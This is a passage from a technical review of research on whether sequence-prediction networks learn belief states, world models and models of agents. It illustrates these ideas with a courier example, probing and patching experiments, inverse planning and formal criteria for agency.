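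Shai and colleagues stress this gap between generating data and predicting it. A predictor has to learn the hidden mechanism and then, for each new sequence, infer what state the mechanism is in, which they call synchronising. The memory this takes also depends on which futures the predictor has to cover. Baltieri and colleagues describe a hidden coin. One action tosses it again, another leaves it as it is, and each action is followed by a noisy reading of the coin. A predictor that must be ready for any series of actions needs infinitely many states, because a long run of "leave it" keeps refining the estimate of the coin. If the actions come from a simple controller that never leaves the coin for more than two steps, a finite number is enough. A network trained on logs of that controller could therefore predict them perfectly from a compact state but fail when a different controller chose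 the actions.

### Belief states in small transformers

The theory describes an ideal predictor. Shai and colleagues tested whether training produces anything like one, using a process simple enough for them to compute every correct belief in advance. The process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three symbols. A belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each observed symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. Because the same three updates, one per symbol, are applied repeatedly, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains small distorted copies of itself.

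They trained a transformer solely to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences. They then ran it on all possible inputs, recorded its activations (64 numbers at each position) after the last layer, and fitted a linear map from those activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that the activations were paired with the wrong beliefs, the mapped activations collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

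The study's best evidence comes from a second process rather than from the fractal. In Mess3, beliefs that lie far apart also give different forecasts of the next symbol, and any good predictor has to represent that forecast at its last layer. The second process separates beliefs from forecasts. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who joins in the middle has to work out where in the cycle he is. There are 36 beliefs he can hold along the way, and many of them give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between next-bit forecasts (0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that didn't yet affect its forecast. The last layer, where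 only the next bit matters, no longer held all of them, and the researchers recovered the full set only by joining the activations of all layers.

Shai and colleagues argue that next-symbol training preserves information beyond the next symbol because a difference between two futures will show up in some later next-symbol forecast, and a predictor that has discarded the difference will then predict less accurately. This is close to a proof for a recurrent network, whose running memory is its only record of the past. A transformer can go back to every earlier symbol in its context, so it could in principle discard the state and rebuild it when needed. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the random-bits task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. Their results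 therefore show what training tends to produce, and come from processes with three to five hidden states. They didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) later trained transformers on the output of two interacting state machines, then wrote a belief from a different history into the activations. The forecast moved about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the inserted belief, and a partial change of belief produced an intermediate forecast. The result is not general, because the method failed to steer forecasts for some other processes. Mohammadpour and Franke, whose tiny networks inferred a hidden parent symbol, add that the earlier belief-state studies examined only cases covered by the training data.

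*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that belief states can be linearly decoded from large language models' activations while the models read sequences from a hidden-state process in their prompt. The decoded information goes beyond correlations between neighbouring symbols. Yet the models' forecasts matched those of a simpler predictor with a shorter memory. For most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on intermediate activations forecast the sequence better than the model's own output did. The models therefore used only part of the information they had about the state, which a probe alone would not have shown.

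### A board and a street map

The Othello experiments came before this work and fit the same theory. In a game with full information, as Shai and colleagues point out, the board determines the chances of all future moves, so an ideal predictor of the transcript would track the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues first found the board in their network with nonlinear probes, after training the network on 20 million game sequences, by the count in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, such probes might have computed the board themselves. Later linear probes removed that suspicion. They coded the squares as "mine" and "yours", which makes sense for a predictor because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players. They would not have worked with the labels "black" and "white", which shows that a probe can fail because the researcher chose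 the wrong variables.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that matched the models' representations to the board without labelled examples. The original finding therefore holds beyond the one small network first tested.

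Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 about the model that gave directions in Manhattan. They had trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and its turns so far. The most accurate model, trained on random walks through the street grid, made legal turns 99% of the time, but the map they reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan. One of their tests applies the rule for predictive states almost directly. It takes two routes of the same length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, samples continuations after one, and checks whether the model also rates them as likely after the other. A model that had merged the two routes into one state would pass, but this one often failed.

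Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk model and found an internal map. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model uses these representations, they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether its next turn would complete the journey from there. This worked in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections, which is a lenient standard. The results for streets were weaker. When the researchers inserted an intersection and fed in a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of the streets.

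The model has the map but still got routes wrong because its representations of intersections interfere with each other. It has to represent 4,516 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. Usually the signal for the true intersection outweighs the others, but it becomes much weaker when the taxi has already made at least sixty moves and is still at least twenty from its destination. This happens in 0.1% of the states on training-like rides and in 5.4% of those in the test from which Vafa and colleagues drew their map. The signal for another intersection can then dominate and raise the probability of a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's real position. In one common type of failure, removing the interference eliminated 80% of the probability that the model gave to illegal turns.

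Beckmann and colleagues also reran the test with two routes. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed, the model located both routes at the correct intersection. When they moved the destination further away but kept the routes the same, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, though the location stayed decodable in 99.8% of cases. So the failures came largely from difficult continuations, and the original conclusion that the model had no coherent map looks wrong. But the criticism of its behaviour still stands, because it made an illegal turn on 25.6% of the rides in which researchers kept forcing detours. Having an internal map did not make its forecasts reliable in unusual conditions.

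Vafa and colleagues made a different criticism in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data about the force on each planet. If it had been using Newtonian mechanics to predict orbits, it should have learned the new task easily. But it predicted the force vectors poorly, and across many solar systems the laws of gravity it used to generalise bore no resemblance to Newton's.

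This test is stricter than the theory of predictive states requires. To forecast the path of a lone planet around a known star, a predictor needs only the planet's position and velocity. It can then continue the ellipse without representing a force, as astronomers did before Newton. A network can therefore hold the whole predictive state and still lack the law that explains why the state changes as it does. But the study also found only a weak tendency to generalise by the true state in Othello and in simple lattice problems, where this explanation doesn't apply. According to Beckmann and colleagues, Vafa's team found signs that networks group together states that permit the same next moves. In the courier example, a network would treat the two A states as nearly the same because they lead to the same prediction for tomorrow.

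### Shortcuts around the state machine

A network can also produce the right state without stepping through the machine. Suppose somebody shuffles three cups eight times and asks for the final order. Updating the order after every shuffle takes eight successive steps. But any two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single one, so a solver can combine the eight in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. This takes three rounds and never computes the order after the fifth shuffle. The method suits transformers, which do much of their work in parallel. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that networks with far fewer layers than the sequence has steps can use such shortcuts to imitate any finite state machine, although the shortcuts their trained networks learned were often brittle on unfamiliar inputs.

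*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that language models use two methods for problems of this kind. One combines shuffles in a hierarchy, as above. The other first determines whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which with three cups narrows the six possible orders to three, and then works out which of the three is right. To tell the methods apart, the researchers probed for whether the number of swaps was odd or even. They also patched in activations from a sequence with a different first shuffle, layer by layer, to see how information reached the end of the sequence. Models that used the hierarchy tended to learn faster and generalise better. Intermediate training tasks could push a model towards either method.

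With ordinary text, a predictor can avoid remembering even more easily, because it can look back. A reader who is asked what is in a particular box after a long story about objects moving between boxes can search for the sentences that mention that box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that language models do roughly this. The contents of the box became readable only at the end, once the question had identified it, and the models did not build up the state of all the boxes as the story went on. They also did not go through the box's history in order from layer to layer. In CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, the evidence suggested that the model processed all the changes in parallel at the last word.

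However, other experiments found a running state. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on counting. A linear probe could read the running count at every depth tested, but shifting the activations changed the answer only at middle depths. The study then gave one of the models, gemma-4-26b, stories about moving objects. It replaced the model's activations around the last event of each story with activations from a story in which that event was different. The model's answers about where the objects were changed accordingly. Yet it still correctly reported what the text had said about the altered event in all 48 stories, and its answer about an object the event didn't involve stayed the same in at least 45 of them, so this model held some of the state separately from its record of the words.

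Despite their apparent conflict, both results are compatible with a network that stores parts of the state where it can and reconstructs the rest from the text. The results come from different models and stories, and finding an updated location late in a story doesn't require a complete table of every object's position.

### Why some networks keep the state and others lose it

A network's success depends partly on how much of the situation each step involves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small models on several puzzles. In a block-stacking puzzle, the best model solved 97% of new puzzles within the training range and 81% of those outside it. On the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, it solved one of nine puzzles, and that one needed only a single move. To decide whether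 a block can move, the model only has to check what is on top of it. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves for $N$ discs, and a good first move depends on all the moves that follow. In the study, a model could also learn which moves were legal without learning which brought it closer to the goal. However, nine puzzles are too few to give a reliable success rate, and these were small models that had to map a puzzle straight to its solution.

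Larger models that can write out their intermediate steps do much better. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* reports that two open reasoning models, gpt-oss 20b and 120b, solved around 95% of problems in a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi when set to high reasoning effort. Such models can write down the positions of the discs and read them back, so their activations don't have to carry the whole state from the first move to the last.

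The number of updates matters too. A transformer layer can use only what earlier layers computed at the same or earlier positions. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that each update therefore pushes the state deeper into the network, out of reach of the shallow layers at later positions. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* found that some models do well with few updates and badly with many. They had more trouble when people in a line swapped places than when the updates changed whole numbers. One likely reason is that a solver can add and subtract numbers in any order, but usually has to apply swaps in the order they happened.

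How much a type of mistake adds to the training loss depends on how often the training data expose it. Taxi rides in training started about nine moves from their destination, against a median of 32 in the test that exposed the bad map, so training put little pressure on the network to keep a strong signal for its position late in a long ride. Similarly, if long runs of parcels were rare in the courier's logs, a network could learn to check only the last ten lines for an empty visit and be right nearly all the time.

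Finally, many tests can't detect a missing state. At a Manhattan intersection, even a random turn has some chance of being legal. In the line of people, if a question concerns somebody who never moved, the model can answer from the opening sentence. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) makes a similar point about tracking people and objects through long documents, where some questions require only the latest relevant update. A network's forecast of where the courier will be tomorrow would not reveal whether it had registered her first empty visit. A tester would have to take two logs, one with that first empty visit and one without, add the same empty visit to both, and check whether the forecasts differ.

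## What makes a model a model of an agent, and not of any other mechanism?

A predictor that passes the two-log test has kept track of the courier's empty visits. An engineer could track the coins in a vending machine in much the same way, and the courier's four-state table contains nothing about what she wants or believes. We need a reason to include goals and beliefs in a predictor's model before we can call it a model of an agent.

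### When goals and beliefs help to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that goals and beliefs belong in a description when they make prediction easier. He contrasts predicting what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics (the physical stance) with treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance).

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go is mechanically a huge list of weights that look arbitrary, but the very short description "it wants to win" predicts a lot about its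 moves.

Representing goals and beliefs also reduces the number of rules a model needs. Suppose the courier can learn where a parcel is in five ways, and that she may want to collect it, avoid it or guard it. A model that links each way of learning directly to an action needs fifteen rules, one for each combination of source and goal. A model that includes her belief about where the parcel is needs only eight, five for how she forms the belief and three for how she acts on it under each goal.

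The courier with the four-state table gives us no such reason. She finds a parcel with probability 3/4 wherever she goes, so wanting parcels doesn't affect which depot she chooses. Her goal becomes useful for predicting her choice once the parcel is in one particular place and she can find out where.

### Inferring goals from actions

A planner starts with a goal and works out the actions. Inverse planning runs this backwards, from the actions to the goal. As Orseau and colleagues recount, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed in 2009 that an observer can infer people's intentions automatically by modelling them as rational planners. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

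$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The planner supplies the first factor on the right. If it never made mistakes, a single step in the wrong direction would rule out a goal completely, so observers usually assume "noisy rationality", where better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot \text{value of the action}}}{\text{sum of the same expression over all actions}}$$

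The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and rarely makes mistakes when $\beta$ is large.

Suppose the courier is on the road between the depots and can step towards A or towards B. A step towards her goal is worth 1, a step away is worth −1, and $\beta$ is 1. She then steps towards A with probability 0.88 if A is her goal and 0.12 if B is. The observer starts with even odds and sees her take a step towards A. The probability that she is going to A is now

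$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88 .$$

After a second step towards A, the probability of A is $0.88^2 / (0.88^2 + 0.12^2)$, or about 0.98. A step back would return it to 0.88. The probability also depends on the prior. If she goes to B nine mornings in ten, the first step raises the probability of A only from 0.10 to 0.45, and the second raises it to 0.86.

Inverse planning also forecasts what she will do. After one step, the chance that her next step is towards A is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79. A model based only on her tendency to keep walking the same way could have learned the same number. The two models' predictions differ when a lorry blocks the road and the only way to A starts with a few steps towards B. The inverse planning model now predicts those steps, but nothing in the habit model would lead it to predict them.

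False beliefs make the inference harder. On Tuesday the parcel is at B, because a colleague moved it overnight, and the courier takes a step towards A. If the observer assumes that she knows where the parcel is, he will conclude with probability 0.88 that she is avoiding it. If he allows that she may be mistaken, there are four possibilities, since she may want the parcel or want to avoid it, and may believe it is at A or at B. If he starts by treating all four as equally likely, then after the step he will assign 0.44 to "wants it and thinks it is at A", 0.44 to "avoids it and thinks it is at B", and 0.06 to each of the other two. Further steps towards A will never help him tell which of the two leading explanations is right.

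The observer can separate her belief from her desire if he knows what she has seen. Suppose he knows she watched the clerk put the parcel on the shelf at A, so he is 95% sure she believes it is still there. From the same single step, he can now infer an 84% probability that she wants the parcel. To make this inference, a predictor has to record what she saw as well as what happened.

The observer also needs a planner, and psychologists disagree about how people get one. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work. According to simulation theory, they use their own decision-making to work out what they would do if they had the other person's beliefs and desires. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes both accounts and calls the Bayesian approach the mainstream way to handle uncertainty in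 this field.

Inverse planning can take a lot of computation. Albrecht and Stone point out that the number of candidate plans often grows exponentially when an agent's actions form complex hierarchies. Learning a state machine from an agent's behaviour is also hard. It is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### Formal criteria for agency

Inverse planning assumes that a system has a goal. Orseau and colleagues wanted to calculate whether the system is an agent in the first place. They compare two kinds of explanation, one that treats the system as a "device" that maps inputs directly to outputs, and another that treats it as an "agent" that chooses actions to serve some goal. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, which they update on the system's behaviour using Bayes' rule.

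The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front. The agent explanations assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. For each explanation, the table gives the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole path, which is the same quantity as a predictor's training loss.

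| Behaviour of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference between the agent and device scores amounts to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow triangle still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. In another run, the triangle changed its target midway. The device explanation initially scored better (64.5 against 92.1, where lower is better), but allowing agents to switch goals reduced the agent explanation's score to 30.3.

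These verdicts depend on which devices and goals the observer considers, as Orseau and colleagues intend. If the list of devices includes every possible computer program, one of them is a general planner that accepts any goal. The description of an agent as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of that planner. A predictor trained on the writing of millions of people therefore benefits much more from learning a planner than one trained on a single courier's log, because it can use the same planner for every writer.

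*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is very good at stopping water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. An experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If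 the mouse switches to trying to go left, that is evidence of agency. The mouse should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice carries it the wrong way most of the time.

Two further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter removes all the effects of the mouse's choice, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the cheese as well. A system that kept adapting would not be doing so for the sake of the outcome.

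Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent, since it would behave the same way if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designer together are an agent, because the designer would have built it differently for a cooler. By the same reasoning, a trained network that no longer learns, such as the Go player, is not an agent on its own. If the rules changed so that the smaller territory won, it would keep playing for the larger one. This conflicts with the intentional stance, which treats the network as an agent because "it wants to win" predicts its moves well under the normal rules.

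*Discovering Agents* therefore requires evidence from intervention, the second of Pearl's levels. If the courier's actions had the same effects throughout a log, we cannot use that log to tell whether she would adapt if those effects changed. The definition does not specify what happens inside the agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it but adds internal requirements, including an "outcome model" that represents how actions lead to outcomes.

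Both tests give a verdict on whether something is an agent, though Orseau and colleagues attach a probability to theirs. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure instead how strongly behaviour points to a goal. They take a goal, find the value of $\beta$ at which a noisily rational agent with that goal best predicts the behaviour, and calculate how much better this prediction is than chance. For a single choice among $n$ options, the score is

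$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(\text{action}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the noisily rational policy and the average is over what the system actually does. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The courier who steps towards her goal with probability 0.88 would score about 0.33. If the parcel is equally often at A and at B and she goes to A regardless, she scores 0 for finding parcels, however regular her habit is.

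The score is also 0 whenever the system can't influence the outcome. This confirms that the courier with the four-state table isn't pursuing parcels, since her choice of depot doesn't affect whether she finds one. Easy goals give low scores too. In a small grid world, the score of an optimal policy fell as MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

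A policy's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher measures. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the outcomes are its own actions, since we can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. The score also applies only to the situations in which the researcher measured it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might help to separate true goals from goals that only happen to fit the observed behaviour.

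Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, build on an approach that examines the system's internal states, which none of these three methods does. An observer assigns a belief to each internal state. This assignment, called an interpretation map, has to be consistent. Whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the old belief correctly updated on that input. The original version uses probabilities and Bayes' rule, and the 2025 version uses sets of possibilities.

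For example, the courier might have three internal states. Before she sees the parcel, the observer reads her state as "A or B". When she sees it at A, her state changes, and he reads the new one as "A". Her state stays the same overnight, even though a colleague may move the parcel. If the observer assumes she knows a colleague may move it, the interpretation fails, because her belief should have gone back to "A or B". The interpretation works if he assumes she believes parcels never move, so her beliefs can be consistent even when they are wrong about the world.

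Virgo and colleagues stress that this is "as if" agency. The observer supplies the goal and the beliefs, and another observer might supply different ones. The choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. But the standard is weak. They prove that an observer can interpret any system that successfully regulates its surroundings as having a model of them, though that model may be trivial.

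### Behaviour does not determine goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) challenges the idea that observing enough behaviour will reveal what an agent wants. It treats a person as a pair of functions, a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. If the courier always goes to the depot where she last saw the parcel, at least three such pairs produce exactly this policy.

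| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the rewards and always goes where she last saw the parcel | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going where she last saw the parcel, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going where she last saw the parcel, 0 otherwise |

In the first row she wants nothing. In the second she wants to do exactly what she does, and in the third she hates what she does and always does what she wants least. More observations can't help us choose between the rows, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

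Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't resolve this ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. Given a program for any pair that fits, we can compute the policy and turn it into one of the three pairs above with a few extra instructions, so these pairs are always close to the simplest possible. A realistic description of a person is probably more complex, because it has to specify all her biases and their strengths. Even if we found the right pair, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward would give another of about the same length with the opposite goals. Taking computing time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

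This refutes the idea that an observer can infer goals from behaviour without assumptions. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that a good predictor needs something like goals and beliefs. All the pairs make the same forecasts, so a predictor can use any of them without losing accuracy. If the courier's behaviour is complicated, the shortest program for the reward function in the second row may itself contain a planner and a goal, since specifying what she does may take more code without them. The choice between pairs matters when someone wants to help her or to know which of her actions are mistakes.

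Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because we often agree about what others want. All the methods for finding goals described above make some assumptions of this kind. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents usually choose the best action, and the proof in *Discovering Agents* assumes that they always do. MacDermott and colleagues leave the sign of the goal open, so always avoiding the cheese scores as high as always finding it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones.

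A text predictor has an advantage over an observer who sees only behaviour, because people write down their judgements about each other. The sentence "she went to A because she thought the parcel was there" attributes to her a goal and a belief that her route alone doesn't determine. A predictor trained on enough such sentences could learn the assumptions people share, including wrong ones.

Another reply is to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. Two exactly opposite goals could explain this. She may want his money and call because her cards make a win likely, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence makes a loss likely. Reading her algorithm would show which goal she has, because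 one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if we can tell which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in practice we would also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, though interpreting that again takes assumptions.

### What a predictor would have to represent

We can turn each criterion into a requirement on a predictor that models the courier and a check on its forecasts. For one check, suppose a red bus runs to A and a blue bus to B.

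| Criterion | What the predictor has to represent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Her possible goals, the best action for each, and how likely each goal is | If the direct road to A is blocked, it forecasts the detour |
| Kenton and colleagues | What she thinks her actions lead to, separately from what they do lead to | If the buses swap routes, it forecasts that she changes bus only if she has heard about it |
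| MacDermott and colleagues | The outcome she wants and how reliably she pursues it | For a more erratic courier with the same goal, it forecasts the same direction with less confidence |
| Virgo and colleagues | A belief of hers that changes only with what she observes | If the parcel moves unseen, the belief stays the same, and it changes when she finds the shelf empty |

The network that Andreas trained on a toy encyclopedia wouldn't meet any of these requirements, because the encyclopedia's writers have fixed beliefs and no goals.

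A predictor could still pass every check by memorising similar cases, so the tests should combine goals, beliefs and obstacles that never occurred together in training. Activation patching can show whether the predictor stores the courier's belief separately from her goal. Researchers would take two stories that differ only in whether she wants the parcel or wants to avoid it. In both, they would replace the activations for "she thinks it is at A" with those for "she thinks it is at B". If the predictor combines a belief with a goal, the same patch should move the forecast from A to B when she wants the parcel, and from B to A when she wants to avoid it.

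## Do networks trained on interacting agents represent each one separately?

Most records of behaviour involve several parties. A chat has two speakers, a chess game has two players, and the courier's log depends on the people who stock the depots as well as on her. A predictor trained on such a record might learn a separate model of each party or a single model of their interaction. Both can forecast the record equally well, but predicting how the courier would behave with a different depot clerk requires a model of her alone.

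### Environment, agent and interaction

Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three things a predictor can model when an agent interacts with an environment. An environment model gives the probabilities of future observations given any sequence of actions. An agent model gives the probabilities of future actions given any sequence of observations. A joint model gives the probabilities of the actions and observations that occur when the two interact, and takes neither as input. Each model groups together pasts that lead to the same forecasts, and because the three forecast different things, each has its own predictive states.

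Their hidden coin, which a controller can toss again or leave alone, shows how much the three can differ. Suppose each reading of the coin is wrong one time in ten. After a toss, a reading of heads makes the odds 9 to 1 that the coin shows heads. If the controller then leaves the coin alone, a second reading of heads raises the odds to 81 to 1. After $n$ readings since the last toss, $k$ of them heads, the odds are $9^{2k-n}$ to 1. Different odds give different forecasts of the next reading, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

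The controller tosses the coin, then leaves it alone once. If the next reading is heads, it leaves the coin alone a second time. Then it starts again with a toss. Three memory states are enough to follow this rule.

The joint model needs five. One covers the moment before a toss, when the old coin no longer matters. Two cover the moment before the controller first leaves the coin alone, when the odds of heads are either 9 to 1 or 1 to 9. The last two cover the moment before the controller leaves the coin alone a second time, when the odds are either 81 to 1 or even.

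| Model | Question it answers | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What will the readings be, for any series of actions? | Infinitely many |
| Agent | What will the controller do, for any series of readings? | 3 |
| Joint | How will the actual exchange continue? | 5 |

A predictor trained on logs of this exchange needs only the five joint states, which don't cover longer waits between tosses. Baltieri and colleagues define a restricted environment model that covers only the actions the controller might take and outputs a failure symbol for any other. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. The joint model doesn't always determine the full environment model.

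In this example, the log covers everything about the controller, because a noisy coin can produce any series of readings. But if an environment never produces certain observations, the agent model is incomplete in the same way. Suppose one courier would go home if she found a depot locked, and another would try the other depot. If neither depot was ever locked during the logged months, their logs would be identical, and we couldn't tell which courier we have even from a perfect forecast of the log.

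### Two agents in a loop

An observer can track two agents separately if the log contains everything they say to each other. Ehrlich and colleagues prove this for agents modelled as transducers, which are state machines, possibly random, that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. In their setup, each transducer's outputs are the other's inputs.

Suppose the courier sends a clerk one request a day and he sends one reply. The observer reads every message but doesn't know whether she is in a hurry or whether he is short of stock. He starts with a probability of 0.4 that she is in a hurry and, independently, 0.7 that the clerk is short of stock. She asks for an early slot, which she does with probability 0.6 if she is in a hurry and 0.3 if she isn't. The clerk refuses, which he does with probability 0.8 if he is short of stock and 0.2 if he isn't. The new beliefs are

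$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.90 .$$

The first calculation uses nothing about the clerk's stock and the second uses nothing about the courier's hurry. Her hurry can influence his reply only through her request, which the observer has already read. The probability that she is in a hurry *and* he is short of stock is therefore still the product of the two beliefs, about 0.52. Ehrlich and colleagues show that this holds at every step if the beliefs are independent at the start. In symbols, the belief about the pair remains

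$$\eta^{\text{pair}} = \eta^{\text{courier}} \otimes \eta^{\text{clerk}},$$

where $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The observer can therefore store the two short lists and ignore the long one.

### Reading and changing one agent's belief

Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether training leads to separate beliefs by training a four-layer transformer to predict the exchanges of two such machines. One was a version of the three-state Mess3 process and the other had two hidden states. Each item was a pair of symbols, one from each machine. Linear probes on the last layer recovered the correct beliefs about both machines with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992 on new sequences.

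However, a high $R^2$ is less impressive here than it seems. When the two machines swapped roles, probes on the untrained network already reached at least 0.83, probably because the latest symbols determine much of the belief. Training cut the unexplained variance from as much as 17% to under 0.5%. Probes fitted to shuffled beliefs explained almost none of the variance.

The patching experiment from an earlier section is better evidence that the beliefs are separate, because the researchers replaced the belief about one machine and left the belief about the other alone. In many cases, no real sequence would produce the resulting combination of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original forecast and the one Bayes' rule gives for that combination. When the researchers moved a belief only halfway, the network's forecast was at least 16 times closer to the correct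 forecast for the halfway belief than to the forecast for either the original or the replacement belief.

The researchers edited the activations along directions they found by predicting the activations from the beliefs. Reversing the probes, which predict the beliefs from the activations, worked less well, apparently because some probes use directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output.

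This method failed in two loops that included a different two-state machine. In one, the edits closed 74% and 90% of the gap. In the other, editing one machine's belief closed 69%, but editing its partner's belief moved the forecast away from the target (−41%). Ehrlich and colleagues checked whether the two beliefs shared too many directions in the activations, but that didn't explain the failure.

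### From two agents to five

Separate beliefs save many more dimensions as the number of agents grows. Ehrlich and colleagues built a network of agents that play the game of telephone in a ring, where each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Each agent has one of three hidden states and one of three outputs waiting to be sent, so a belief about it consists of nine probabilities. These add up to 1, so eight numbers determine them. With $N$ agents, separate beliefs therefore need $8N$ dimensions, while a single belief about every combination of the agents' states needs $9^N - 1$.

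| Agents | Separate beliefs | One joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

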